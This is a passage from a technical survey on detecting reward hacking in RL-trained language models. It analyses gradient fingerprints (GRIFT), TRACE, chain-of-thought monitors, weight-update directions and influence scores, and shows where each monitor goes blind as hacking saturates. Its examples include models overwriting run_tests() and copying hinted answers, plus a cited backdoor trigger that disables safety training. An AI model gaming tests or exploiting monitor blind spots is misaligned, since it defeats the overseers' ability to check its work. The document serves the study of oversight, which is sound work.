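This is true on average but not for every rollout. The same work shows that, when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the share of rollouts whose advantage exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ in magnitude is at most $(G-1)\sigma^2/(G\epsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. For groups of eight ($G = 8$), a success rate of 99% and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 3.5%. The actual share is about 1%, which is nearly all of the failures, because a rare failure still has an advantage of large magnitude.

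Mishra and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, which can keep the full gradient away from zero. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, derive the weight that GRPO puts on each token's score gradient when the penalty is present. At an advantage of zero, the weight that remains is

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right),$$

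where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and the fraction compares the token's probability under the reference model and the current policy. If training has made a token more likely, this weight is negative. A detector that reads the full gradient may therefore give a negative reading while the model hacks on every problem.

### From a small gradient to a small reading

How the detector compares vectors determines whether a small gradient gives a small reading. We suppose that the score gradient from the earlier example, (3, 4), comes from a hack and that the target gradient, (1, 0), represents hacking in general. The table shows the readings for the advantages that GRPO would assign in a group of eight.

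| The hack's place in its group | Advantage | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only pass | +2.65 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| One of seven passes | +0.38 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| One of eight passes | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| The only failure, because its code crashes | −2.65 | −7.9 | −0.6 |

The crashed hack shows the same behaviour as the others, but its reading has the opposite sign because the sign depends on whether the answer earned a reward. A detector that uses only the cosine of the score gradient would give 0.6 in all four rows, so vanishing advantages do not affect it.

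The cosine is independent of the advantage's size only if the advantage multiplies the whole gradient. Suppose the KL penalty adds a fixed (−0.05, 0) to the gradient. With an advantage of 1, the gradient is (2.95, 4) and the cosine is 0.59. With an advantage of 0.01, the gradient is (−0.02, 0.04) and the cosine is −0.45.

Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, use the cosine to choose training tasks. Their model generates its own software-repair tasks and is rewarded when a task's gradient points the same way as a target gradient from held-out tasks. They argue that trivial or impossible tasks get low cosines "by construction", since their gradients are near zero. The table shows that this is wrong for small but nonzero gradients, because a task that the model solves seven times out of eight can have a cosine as high as any other. When the gradient is exactly zero, whether the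 claim holds depends on the software, which often adds a small constant to the denominator and so returns a cosine of 0. In their experiments, using the cosine led to a score of 50.4% on a benchmark of 500 software issues, against 49.4% for the dot product, but this difference of five issues is too small to settle which measure is better.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation preserves the gradient's direction. This holds within a group, where the division multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number. But each group has its own standard deviation, so the division changes the groups' relative weights in the batch gradient. Suppose one group of eight has four passes and a gradient along (1, 0), while another has seven passes and a gradient along (0, 1). The division changes the sum of their gradients from (0.25, 0.11), at 24° to the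 first axis, to (0.50, 0.33), at 33°. It can therefore change the batch gradient's cosine with a target direction even though it preserves each group's direction.

### Loss of size

A detector's scores can shrink. If they all shrink by the same factor, the problem is easy to fix. Shu and colleagues, for example, weight each rollout by its score divided by the average positive score, so a hundredfold fall in every score would leave the weights unchanged. The ranking of the rollouts would also stay the same, although a fixed alarm threshold would no longer work.

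Readings do not all shrink by the same factor, however, and the target gradient may shrink as well. Suppose the policy makes a single choice. It hacks with probability $p$ and earns 1, or it makes an honest attempt, fails and earns 0. Its only parameter is the log-odds of hacking. With the expected reward as baseline, a hack has an advantage of $1-p$ and a score gradient of $1-p$. If the target is the gradient of the hacking rate, which is $p(1-p)$, then the influence scores are

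$$\text{hack: } p(1-p)^3, \qquad \text{honest failure: } p^3(1-p).$$

The hack's score and the honest failure's score are both 0.0625 at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.99$, the hack's score has fallen by a factor of about 63,000, and the honest failure's by a factor of 6.4. The average over rollouts is $p^2(1-p)^2$. The update and the target each contribute a factor of $p(1-p)$, so their dot product shrinks faster than either does alone.

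The honest failure's score is also positive, and at $p = 0.99$ it is almost 10,000 times the hack's. The scores correctly measure influence, because penalising the rare honest attempt is now the main thing that makes hacking more likely. But an overseer who assumed the highest-scoring answers were hacks would flag the honest ones.

Whether a target shrinks depends on how it is built. Xiao and colleagues build theirs from advantage-weighted rollouts, eight for each of 100 held-out tasks. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for tracing behaviour to training data, offers a similar method. A language model grades how strongly each of several rollouts shows a behaviour, and the library computes the gradient of a GRPO loss on those grades. If every rollout shows the behaviour equally, the grades are equal and the target is zero.

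Targets built from fixed example answers last longer. Razin and colleagues point out that the gradient of a supervised loss need not vanish unless the loss is close to its minimum. Shu and colleagues build such a target from reasoning that people preferred. A target built from example hacks would still shrink once the model had learned to produce them. Computing the target once and keeping it avoids the shrinkage, but the target becomes outdated as the policy changes. When Xiao and colleagues kept one target for all three rounds of training, instead of recomputing it each round, the benchmark score fell by 1.4 points.

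### Loss of coverage

Coverage is the share of rollouts with a nonzero gradient. Rescaling cannot restore it, because a zero gradient stays zero at any scale. Yu and colleagues logged a run on competition mathematics in which the zero-variance groups contained more than 46 million tokens. According to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), loss and accuracy look stable while groups stop contributing, so the usual training charts do not reveal the problem. An overseer has to log the share of zero-variance groups separately.

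When the success rate is near 1, the remaining groups are those in which at least one attempt failed, so they are not a random sample. For the coding model, a detector would catch hacks mainly on the prompts where hacking is least reliable.

A target built from reward differences also loses coverage, which makes it noisier. Xiao and colleagues computed their target from two independent sets of rollouts, and the correlation between the two results was 0.61 with 100 held-out tasks and 0.34 with 20. If 80 of the 100 tasks produced zero-variance groups, only the other 20 would contribute to the target, and it would presumably be about as noisy as one computed from 20 tasks.

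### Loss of contrast

Some detectors learn to recognize hacks by comparing them with other answers, which becomes less reliable when almost no other answers are left. In a sample of 512 answers, a hacking rate of 50% leaves 256 honest ones, and a rate of 99% leaves about five. If individual gradients are equally noisy, the measured difference between the average hack and the average honest answer is five times as noisy at 99% as at 50%. Clustering has a further problem, which Wang and colleagues observed once hacks exceeded 90% of answers. The algorithm favors clusters of similar size, so it tends to split the hacks into separate clusters.

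Contrast may be low even in a group with both passes and failures. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, an open model, on school mathematics and measured how many independent directions the rollouts' gradient contributions covered. The effective number stayed near two throughout training, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. If the contributions mostly separate passes from failures, few directions remain to distinguish honest passes from hacks. The experiment did not include hacks, so it did not test this directly.

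An overseer can compute a score gradient for any text, so it could save honest answers from early in training and recompute their gradients under the current model. This would restore the number of honest examples. But the current model would assign the old answers low probability, and the detector might separate them from current answers on that basis alone.

### Loss of meaning

A detector's reading can stay large and available for every rollout but start to track something other than the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a case of this at saturation, where labelling rollouts by fluency (how probable an answer is under the model) gives nearly the same labels as labelling them by the behaviour.

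Score gradients are prone to this loss because confident tokens contribute little to them. Suppose an answer contains one token that starts the hack and 20 that choose variable names, each with probability 0.5, and that their contributions to the gradient are equally long and at right angles to each other. The cosine between the whole score gradient and the hack token's direction is $1/\sqrt{21}$, or 0.22. If the hack token's probability rises to 0.99 and the others stay the same, the cosine falls to 0.0045. This calculation doesn't use the advantage, and the cosine ignores the gradient's overall length, so the drop comes from a change in the gradient's direction, which now almost entirely reflects the choice of variable names.

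Measurements confirm that improbable tokens dominate the gradient. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and found that gradient norms were roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the model's token probabilities in nearly the same pattern as updating all of them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the gradient from tokens with probabilities below 0.2 was about four times as long as the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long as the full one. A subset's gradient can be longer than the full gradient because gradients from different tokens can cancel. Both papers studied advantage-weighted gradients, but the dependence on probability comes from the score.

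A gradient can also reflect an example's format more than its meaning, even early in training. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients of supervised examples. After a correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine near 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format, such as true/false and multiple choice, had a cosine near 0. The pattern held from early pretraining to the end of post-training, so convergence did not cause it. These supervised gradients are score gradients apart from sign and scaling, which suggests that a target made from hacks in one format could reflect the format more than the hacking.

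### Detecting learning and detecting behaviour

A detector that has lost all its signal and reads zero for every rollout may be correct. A rollout with no gradient teaches the model nothing, so a method for finding the rollouts that taught it something should return zero.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) accept this in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned language models on sentences that state facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences behind a given answer. They argue that if a model knew a fact before fine-tuning, no method should be expected to identify a fine-tuning sentence as its source. They call this saturation, and to avoid it they built a second test from facts about invented entities. Wang and colleagues similarly consider late detection of reward hacking less relevant in practice,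 because early detection leaves time to intervene.

The objection is right about learning, but the behaviour already learned remains in the model. A coding model that overwrites `run_tests()` in every answer will keep doing so after its gradients have vanished. A detector of learning finds the rollouts that change a tendency, so it is the right tool for deciding which rollouts to discard, and its zeros do no harm there. Deciding whether to release the model requires knowing whether it has the tendency now. Zeros from an advantage-weighted detector can't show this, because the detector gives zeros whenever every answer in a batch earns full reward, whether the answers are honest or hacks.

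An overseer could try to infer behaviour from learning by adding up the readings. TracIn, the method behind many influence scores, sums the dot products over training steps to approximate the total change in the behaviour. A large total would remain after the individual readings had faded. This works only if the detector runs from the beginning, the approximation errors stay small, and the overseer knows the starting level. For instance, Ward and colleagues' larger model already hacked in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning began, because of earlier supervised training, and a total that starts with reinforcement learning would omit this hacking.

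The entries in the table below follow from the definitions above, not from experiments. A "supervised target" is a target gradient built from fixed example answers, and a "reward-based target" is one built from differences in reward or grade.

| Detector | Size | Coverage | Contrast | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of advantage-weighted gradient with supervised target | Lost | Lost | Kept | At risk: rare failures can outscore hacks |
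| Dot product of advantage-weighted gradient with reward-based target | Lost twice over | Lost for rollouts and target | Lost: the target needs differing rollouts | At risk: rare failures can outscore hacks |
| Cosine of advantage-weighted gradient with supervised target | Kept until exactly zero | Lost | Kept | At risk: the sign depends on reward |
| Cosine of score gradient with supervised target | Kept | Kept | Kept | At risk: format, fluency and uncertain tokens |
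| Clusters of normalised score gradients | Kept | Kept | Lost | At risk: format, fluency and uncertain tokens |
| Gradient routing by an outside label | Label kept, routed update shrinks | Lost: nothing to route | Kept | Depends on the label |

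## Gradient fingerprints and update directions as signs of reward hacking

Every answer has a score gradient, whatever its reward, so a detector built on these gradients should still work when advantages vanish. GRIFT (short for Gradient Fingerprint), a method from Wang and colleagues, provides a test of this. It works well while hacking spreads and fails once hacking dominates, but shrinking gradients do not explain the failure. Another way to avoid the problem of vanishing advantages is to examine the total change in the weights since training began, which remains even when the weights stop changing.

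### How GRIFT works

GRIFT takes a batch of prompts and answers from one checkpoint and first selects which layers of the network to use. Each layer transforms each token's vector. GRIFT measures the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after each layer, averages it over the dataset, and keeps the five layers with the lowest average, on the reasoning that layers that change their input more do more of the computation.

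It then attaches LoRA adapters to the attention matrices of those layers and computes the gradient, with respect to the adapters, of the answer's language-modelling loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This loss is minus the answer's log-probability, so its gradient is the score gradient with the sign reversed. The calculation uses no reward or advantage, so an answer from a group in which all eight passed gets a fingerprint just as the only passing answer in a group does. A random projection compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers, and GRIFT divides the resulting vector by its norm. An answer's fingerprint would therefore stay the same if its gradient became a thousand times smaller without changing direction.

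K-means then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. The algorithm assigns each fingerprint to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. To identify the cluster of hacks, a reviewer reads the 16 answers closest to each centre. In the experiments the reviewer was GPT-5.3, a language model that was not told what the loophole was. The cluster with the larger share of honest-looking answers is labelled honest.

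Each answer finally gets a hacking score between 0 and 1,

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}} + e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{hack}}$ and $d_{\text{honest}}$ are its squared distances from the two centres, $\mu_{\text{hack}}$ and $\mu_{\text{honest}}$. Because every fingerprint $F$ has length one, expanding the squares gives

$$d_{\text{honest}} - d_{\text{hack}} = 2\,F \cdot (\mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}) + \text{constant},$$

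and $S$ depends only on this difference. GRIFT therefore compares each fingerprint with a single reference direction, which it works out afresh from every batch.

### Results against two other monitors

Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two methods that do not use gradients. One is a chain-of-thought monitor, a large language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether the answer is a hack. The other is TRACE, introduced in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). TRACE relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than doing the task. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. A model that copies a hint can earn the reward after very little reasoning, so the area under its curve of reward against reasoning length is large. TRACE flags an answer if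 this area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

The tests covered three tasks. In BigMath, the prompt disguises the correct answer as a problem number, and in APPS, a collection of programming problems, the prompt contains a solution. For both, the true labels came from a counterfactual test that replaces the correct hint with a wrong one. An answer counts as honest if the model still succeeds with the wrong hint, and as a hack if it succeeds only with the correct one. AR-LSAT consists of multiple-choice logic questions, which the model can exploit by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether its reasoning was sound.

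The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that belong to the target class) with recall (the share of that class the detector flags). On AR-LSAT, GRIFT scored around 80%, TRACE about 60% and the text monitor about 40%. On APPS, their scores were around 80%, 60% and 10%, respectively. On BigMath, GRIFT reached 77% at training step 5, while in the early steps TRACE never exceeded 53% and the text monitor never exceeded 43%.

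GRIFT had an advantage over the other methods because a reviewer inspected 32 answers at each checkpoint. The reviewer overestimated how many answers were honest. On APPS, it judged 94% to 100% of its sample from the honest cluster to be honest, compared with 55% to 59% under the counterfactual test. But by the same test, only about 9% of answers in the other cluster were honest, so the reviewer still correctly identified which cluster was more honest.

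Surface features do not seem to explain the result. Hacks and honest answers were similar in length, and their gradients had similar norms. On BigMath, the average gradient norm was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest answers at step 5, and 0.27 for hacks and 0.22 for honest answers at step 10. The score gradients of hacks were not shrinking, at least over those early steps.

### Using fingerprints to choose training data

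In another experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over and sampled new responses to the training problems. They kept the responses with correct final answers, removed suspected hacks with a detector, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For BigMath and APPS, a response counts as correct only if it passes the counterfactual test.

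| Training | BigMath | APPS | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the loophole throughout | 48.4 | 36.5 | n/a |
| With the loophole, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Early checkpoint, before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

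Of the fine-tuned models, the one trained on GRIFT's selection did best on every task, though on BigMath it beat the one trained on TRACE's by only nine of 440 test problems. The difference was clearer in the selected data, where 88% of GRIFT's choices on BigMath passed the counterfactual test, against 71% of TRACE's. On APPS, the model fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection also relied less on the hint. Its accuracy on prompts containing the solution fell from 49.5% to 32.8%, whereas on BigMath it rose slightly, from 42.0% to 45.7%. The starting checkpoints for BigMath and APPS came from steps 10 and 20, before almost every answer was a hack, so the experiment does not test GRIFT on a saturated policy.

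### The collapse at step 20

On BigMath, hacks made up 92% of answers by step 20, and GRIFT's F1 score collapsed. Wang and colleagues also tried three detectors that use no gradients. Two cluster the answers, one by a text embedding (a vector that summarises the text) and the other by the model's hidden states (its internal activations) in the same five layers. The third is a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states.

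| Detector | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Text embeddings, clustered | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Hidden states, clustered | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

All the clustering methods collapsed at the same time, including those that never compute a gradient. This suggests a loss of contrast, because the batch no longer contained enough honest answers to form a separate cluster. The classifier did not collapse, but it had performed poorly from the start, so its stability is weak evidence that labels would solve the problem.

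Other methods that work without labels have the same difficulty. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a benchmark on which principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the activations, had an F1 score of 0.695 when half the examples showed the concept, but 0.038 when only 1% did.

Wang and colleagues blame the tendency of clustering to produce balanced groups. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes this as the "uniform effect", and a short calculation shows where it comes from. K-means looks for the split that removes the most squared distance between fingerprints and their centres. Suppose a share $h$ of the answers is honest and the average hack lies a distance $D$ from the average honest answer. Separating the two groups removes $h(1-h)D^2$ per answer. But the fingerprints also vary in ways unrelated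 to hacking, such as the topic of the problem. If that variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, cutting the batch in half by topic removes $(2/\pi)s^2$. The honest answers get their own cluster only if

$$D > \frac{0.8\,s}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}.$$

$D$ must exceed $1.6s$ when hacks and honest answers are equally common, $2.9s$ when 8% of answers are honest, and $8s$ when 1% are. K-means can therefore miss a difference at step 20 that it found easily at step 10, even if the difference hasn't shrunk.

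The published numbers do not entirely fit this account. If 92% of answers are hacks and K-means splits the answers into two equal clusters, the F1 score for finding hacks cannot fall below 0.59. With an even split, a score of 0.16 is plausible only if F1 measures success at finding honest answers, where random guessing would score 0.14. But when Wang and colleagues checked their cluster labels at step 20 with the counterfactual test, they found that 47% of answers in one cluster were honest, compared with 4.5% in the other. If 8% of all answers were honest, those shares imply a very uneven split and an F1 score of nearly 0.5 for finding honest answers. These results are hard to reconcile, but the tenfold difference between the clusters suggests that the fingerprints still contained information about hacking when the detector's score collapsed.

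GRIFT's score also fell on AR-LSAT, from 83% at step 5 to 77% at step 25, but for a different reason. By step 25 the fingerprints had formed three visible groups, and K-means still divided them into two.

### Keeping a reference from earlier in training

GRIFT recomputes its clusters at every checkpoint. An overseer could instead keep the cluster centres from step 10, when both kinds of answer were common, and reuse them at step 20. Even a batch made up entirely of hacks would then cause no problem, because no new clustering would be needed. The overseer would have to keep the same adapters and random projection, or the old and new fingerprints would not be comparable.

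The stored direction could still go out of date. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports this problem for a fixed probe on activations. In one run that penalised answers the probe flagged, the model never hacked, but its internal representations shifted and the share of hacks the probe could detect fell from 89% to 48%. GRIFT does not put its score into the reward, so it puts no such pressure on the model's representations. Its fingerprints can drift anyway, because the tokens that carry out a hack contribute less to the score gradient as the model becomes certain of them.

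An overseer could instead build the reference from honest answers that the current model writes to problems with no loophole. Unlike answers saved from early in training, these would not be improbable under the current model, but the fingerprints might then reflect the difference in prompts more than the difference in behaviour.

TRACE offers some evidence that a stored reference can work late in training. Its threshold is set from the initial policy and never changes, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues report F1 scores near 1.0 in their mathematics runs. Their test set included successful answers to loophole-free versions of the problems, so it did not depend on the hacking model to answer honestly when the loophole was present. But the threshold will be too high if the initial policy already hacks, and a model that keeps writing after it has found the answer will also look as though it is hacking.

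### The direction of accumulated updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, look for hacking in the weights themselves. For each weight matrix they take the total change since the start of training, $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$, and apply singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

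$$\Delta W_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part responds to inputs that lie along $v_i$ and adds a multiple of $u_i$ to the layer's output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the part's strength, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. Deng and colleagues compare the leading output direction, $u_1$, at steps 20 and 80. They measure similarity by the cosine between the two directions. To compare several directions at once, they average the cosines from canonical correlation analysis.

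They trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BigMath with the answer hidden in the prompt. In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run that ended in reward hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. Comparing the top five directions gave slightly lower values for both runs but still showed a clear gap between them.

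The change up to step 80 includes the change up to step 20, which matters when interpreting these values. If all steps have the same length and point the same way, the cosine between the two accumulated changes is 1. If the steps have equal length but are all at right angles to each other, it is $\sqrt{20/80} = 0.5$. If, again with equal lengths, the first 20 steps point one way and the next 60 point in a single new direction at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.32. These cosines are for the whole weight change, whereas the leading direction $u_1$ can switch abruptly when a new component outgrows the old one. Such a switch could explain the observed values below 0.1.

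Legitimate learning might also change the direction of a model's updates, for example when the model has mastered algebra and starts to improve at geometry. Deng and colleagues compared a hacking run with a clean one, so they did not test whether their measure can distinguish a hack from a legitimate new skill.

### Holding the updates to a trusted direction

Deng and colleagues use the same idea to prevent hacking. They run a few supervised training steps on clean data and take the leading $K$ output directions of the resulting weight change, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning they replace each gradient $G$ with

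$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^\top G,$$

where $\Lambda$ weights each direction by its share of the singular values. The projected gradient can change the layer's output only along trusted directions.

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within about 50 steps. With a single trusted direction, the model did not reach that level in 400 steps, and with five or ten directions it remained unhacked until step 200. Deng and colleagues measured the true reward without the loophole. It fell to zero after two passes through the data in ordinary training, but was 0.51 to 0.53 with the projection. The true reward also ended at zero with two existing methods that smooth the optimisation.

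It is less clear that the directions worked because they were trustworthy. The approach builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), in which Cai, Cao and colleagues found that the leading part of the weight change alone recovers about 99% of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. They did not find this in supervised fine-tuning, the source of the trusted directions. *GRRR* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, its changes are nearly at right angles to the supervised ones, although the two align more closely when both start separately from the same base model.

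Restricting updates to a few directions might help no matter which directions one chooses. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, paused training every ten steps and kept only the leading part of the run's own accumulated change. Training reward was lower than in ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was almost as good, and the method needed no clean reference data. A comparison with random directions would show how much the clean data contribute to Deng and colleagues' result. Deng and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one loophole.

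The restriction may also have a drawback. When Ye and colleagues kept only the leading part of the weight change in five finished models, scores on a safety benchmark fell by about four points in four of them. The fifth, which had also received supervised training, improved. A detector that reads only $u_1$ also ignores most of the weight change by size, because most of it lay outside the leading part.

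### Whether accumulated updates escape the decay

Accumulated updates do not fade as the gradients from individual rollouts do, because adding zeros to a sum does not shrink it. If the coding model learns to overwrite `run_tests()` by step 50 and every later group has zero variance, the weight change that produced the habit is still there at step 500, apart from the effects of weight decay or a KL penalty.

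Accumulated weight changes may even keep growing. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics with GRPO for 500 steps, until performance levelled off. In the model whose weights they analysed step by step, the change along the leading direction followed a nearly straight line throughout. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similarly straight paths in 13 settings. The pattern persisted when they replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain gradient descent, so the optimiser's rescaling of small gradients cannot be the whole explanation. They argue that noise in individual updates cancels out, leaving a steady drift along frequently rewarded patterns.

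Their theory seems at first to contradict the decay of gradients. It approximates the GRPO gradient by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v_R,$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $v_R$ is the average score gradient of successful answers at the start of training. This expression grows as $p$ approaches 1. But $v_R$ stays at its initial value, and the theorem's error bound also grows without limit as the rewards become uniform. Under the current policy, score gradients average to zero over all answers, so the average for successes is $-\frac{1-p}{p}$ times the average for failures. Substituting that for $v_R$ gives a gradient proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which goes to zero.

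The straight-line theory therefore describes training at intermediate success rates, not at saturation. Wei and colleagues' models had probably not saturated either, since their accuracy on the MATH test set levelled off between 71.5% and 88.5%. A model that has found a universal hack can get much closer to 100%.

Accumulated change can also mislead an overseer who compares the wrong checkpoints. In Deng and colleagues' ordinary training, hacking took over at around step 50, between the two checkpoints they compared. If the weights had stopped moving by step 80, comparing steps 80 and 140 would have given a similarity of 1, higher than in the clean run, even though the model hacked nearly every problem. Comparing every later checkpoint with step 20 would avoid this, because the similarity would stay low.

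The sum can help an overseer recognise the behaviour afterwards, though it does not identify the rollouts responsible. Zhong and Raghunathan take the leading output directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, then measure how closely the model's activations on new text align with those directions. Across nine setups, their method flagged 93% to 100% of the cases in which a secret trigger switched off a model's safety training, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Some of the models had learned the trigger through PPO on poisoned data.

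The method raises an alarm when an activation falls outside the range seen so far, which suits a trigger that almost never appears. If a coding model overwrote the tests on every problem, the activations produced by hacking would fall within that range and raise no alarm. The overseer would have to set the range on text where the hack cannot occur, such as ordinary conversation, and any programming problem might then set off the alarm.

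## Influence scores over the course of training

The total change in a model's weights doesn't show which rollouts caused it. Influence scores divide that change among the rollouts. They are also the detectors most vulnerable to convergence, because each score is the product of two gradients, and both can vanish.

### Tracing a change back to single examples

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the usual method, TracIn, for supervised learning. Suppose a model takes one small step of gradient descent on a single training example $z$, with learning rate $\eta_t$, so that its parameters change by $\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$. The dot-product approximation for small steps, which is a first-order Taylor expansion, then gives the fall in the loss on some other example $z'$:

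$$\ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

TracIn adds up the right-hand side over every step that used $z$. If a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each example's contribution is its own dot product divided by $b$. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes in loss at single steps had a correlation of 0.978.

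If we use the actual changes in loss instead of the approximation, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $z'$. Suppose we replace the loss with the rate at which the coding model overwrites `run_tests()`, and that rate has reached 99%. It can rise by only one more percentage point, so the exact scores of all later rollouts add up to at most 0.01. A later rollout can score higher than that only if others have negative scores.

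Garima and colleagues noticed this effect in supervised learning in 2020. They advise against using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from after convergence, because the gradients there are tiny and add little to the sum. In their digit experiment, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full sum better than scores from the last checkpoint.

Replaying every training step takes too much compute for most people, so the practical version of TracIn computes the dot products only at a handful of saved checkpoints. This may make it less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The ideal version assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which is unrealistic according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

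Classical influence functions have stricter requirements. They estimate how the loss on $z'$ would change if one removed $z$ from the dataset and trained the model again, using

$$\nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z),$$

up to sign and scale, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The derivation assumes that the model sits at the minimum of a loss on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the policy writes new data every round, and it is near an optimum only at the end, if at all. TracIn needs neither assumption, because it follows the path that training actually took. It also avoids the Hessian, which for a model with seven billion parameters would have 49 quintillion entries.

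Removing a training example is also a poor test of its influence when the data contain near-copies, as Garima and colleagues point out. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, even if the model learned everything it knows about the subject from the copies together. A policy that has settled on a reward hack keeps producing near-copies, and TracIn gives each one a share of the credit.

### Normalising away the size

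TracIn has a weakness that appears well before convergence. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated it with a deliberately easy test in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These classifiers called every new zero an aeroplane, whereas classifiers trained without the zeros called about half of them frogs. The 150 images clearly caused the difference, yet no existing influence method, including TracIn, consistently ranked any of them among the five most influential examples.

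The classifiers had learned the zeros so easily that the losses on the zeros were usually several orders of magnitude below those on the photographs, and a low loss means a small gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They also point out that a group of similar examples can cause it together, since each one lowers the loss on the rest.

Their remedy is to divide every gradient by its length. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

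$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')\big).$$

With normalised gradients, the top five examples were consistently zeros, and a standard measure of ranking quality improved by a factor of up to 25. Another variant normalises each layer separately. In one of the networks tested, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they could outweigh the layers in between.

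A GAS score is a cosine, so it does not depend on the size of a nonzero advantage. But GAS scores no longer add up to the change in behaviour, and large gradients do move the model more, as Hammoudeh and Lowd stress. In the earlier example of a policy with a single choice, an honest failure scored almost 10,000 times as high as a hack once the hacking rate reached 99%. GAS would give both a score of 1, because both updates make hacking more likely, so an overseer still couldn't tell from the scores which was the hack.

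### One buffer at a time

TracIn tracks how the parameters change during training, but in reinforcement learning each update also changes the data that the policy will produce next. PPO alternates between collecting a buffer of experience and training on it, so the data are fixed within each round. *A Snapshot of Influence* therefore scores each record in a buffer only for its effect on that round's update.

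A record is a single decision. It holds the state $s_i$, the action $a_i$, the reward, the action's log-probability, the critic's value estimate and the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Its score is the dot product of its gradient with that of a target $f$, summed over the steps in the round that used it. There are two targets. The action target, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, asks which records made the policy more likely to take a particular action $a$ in a particular state $s$. The return target asks which records helped the policy earn reward:

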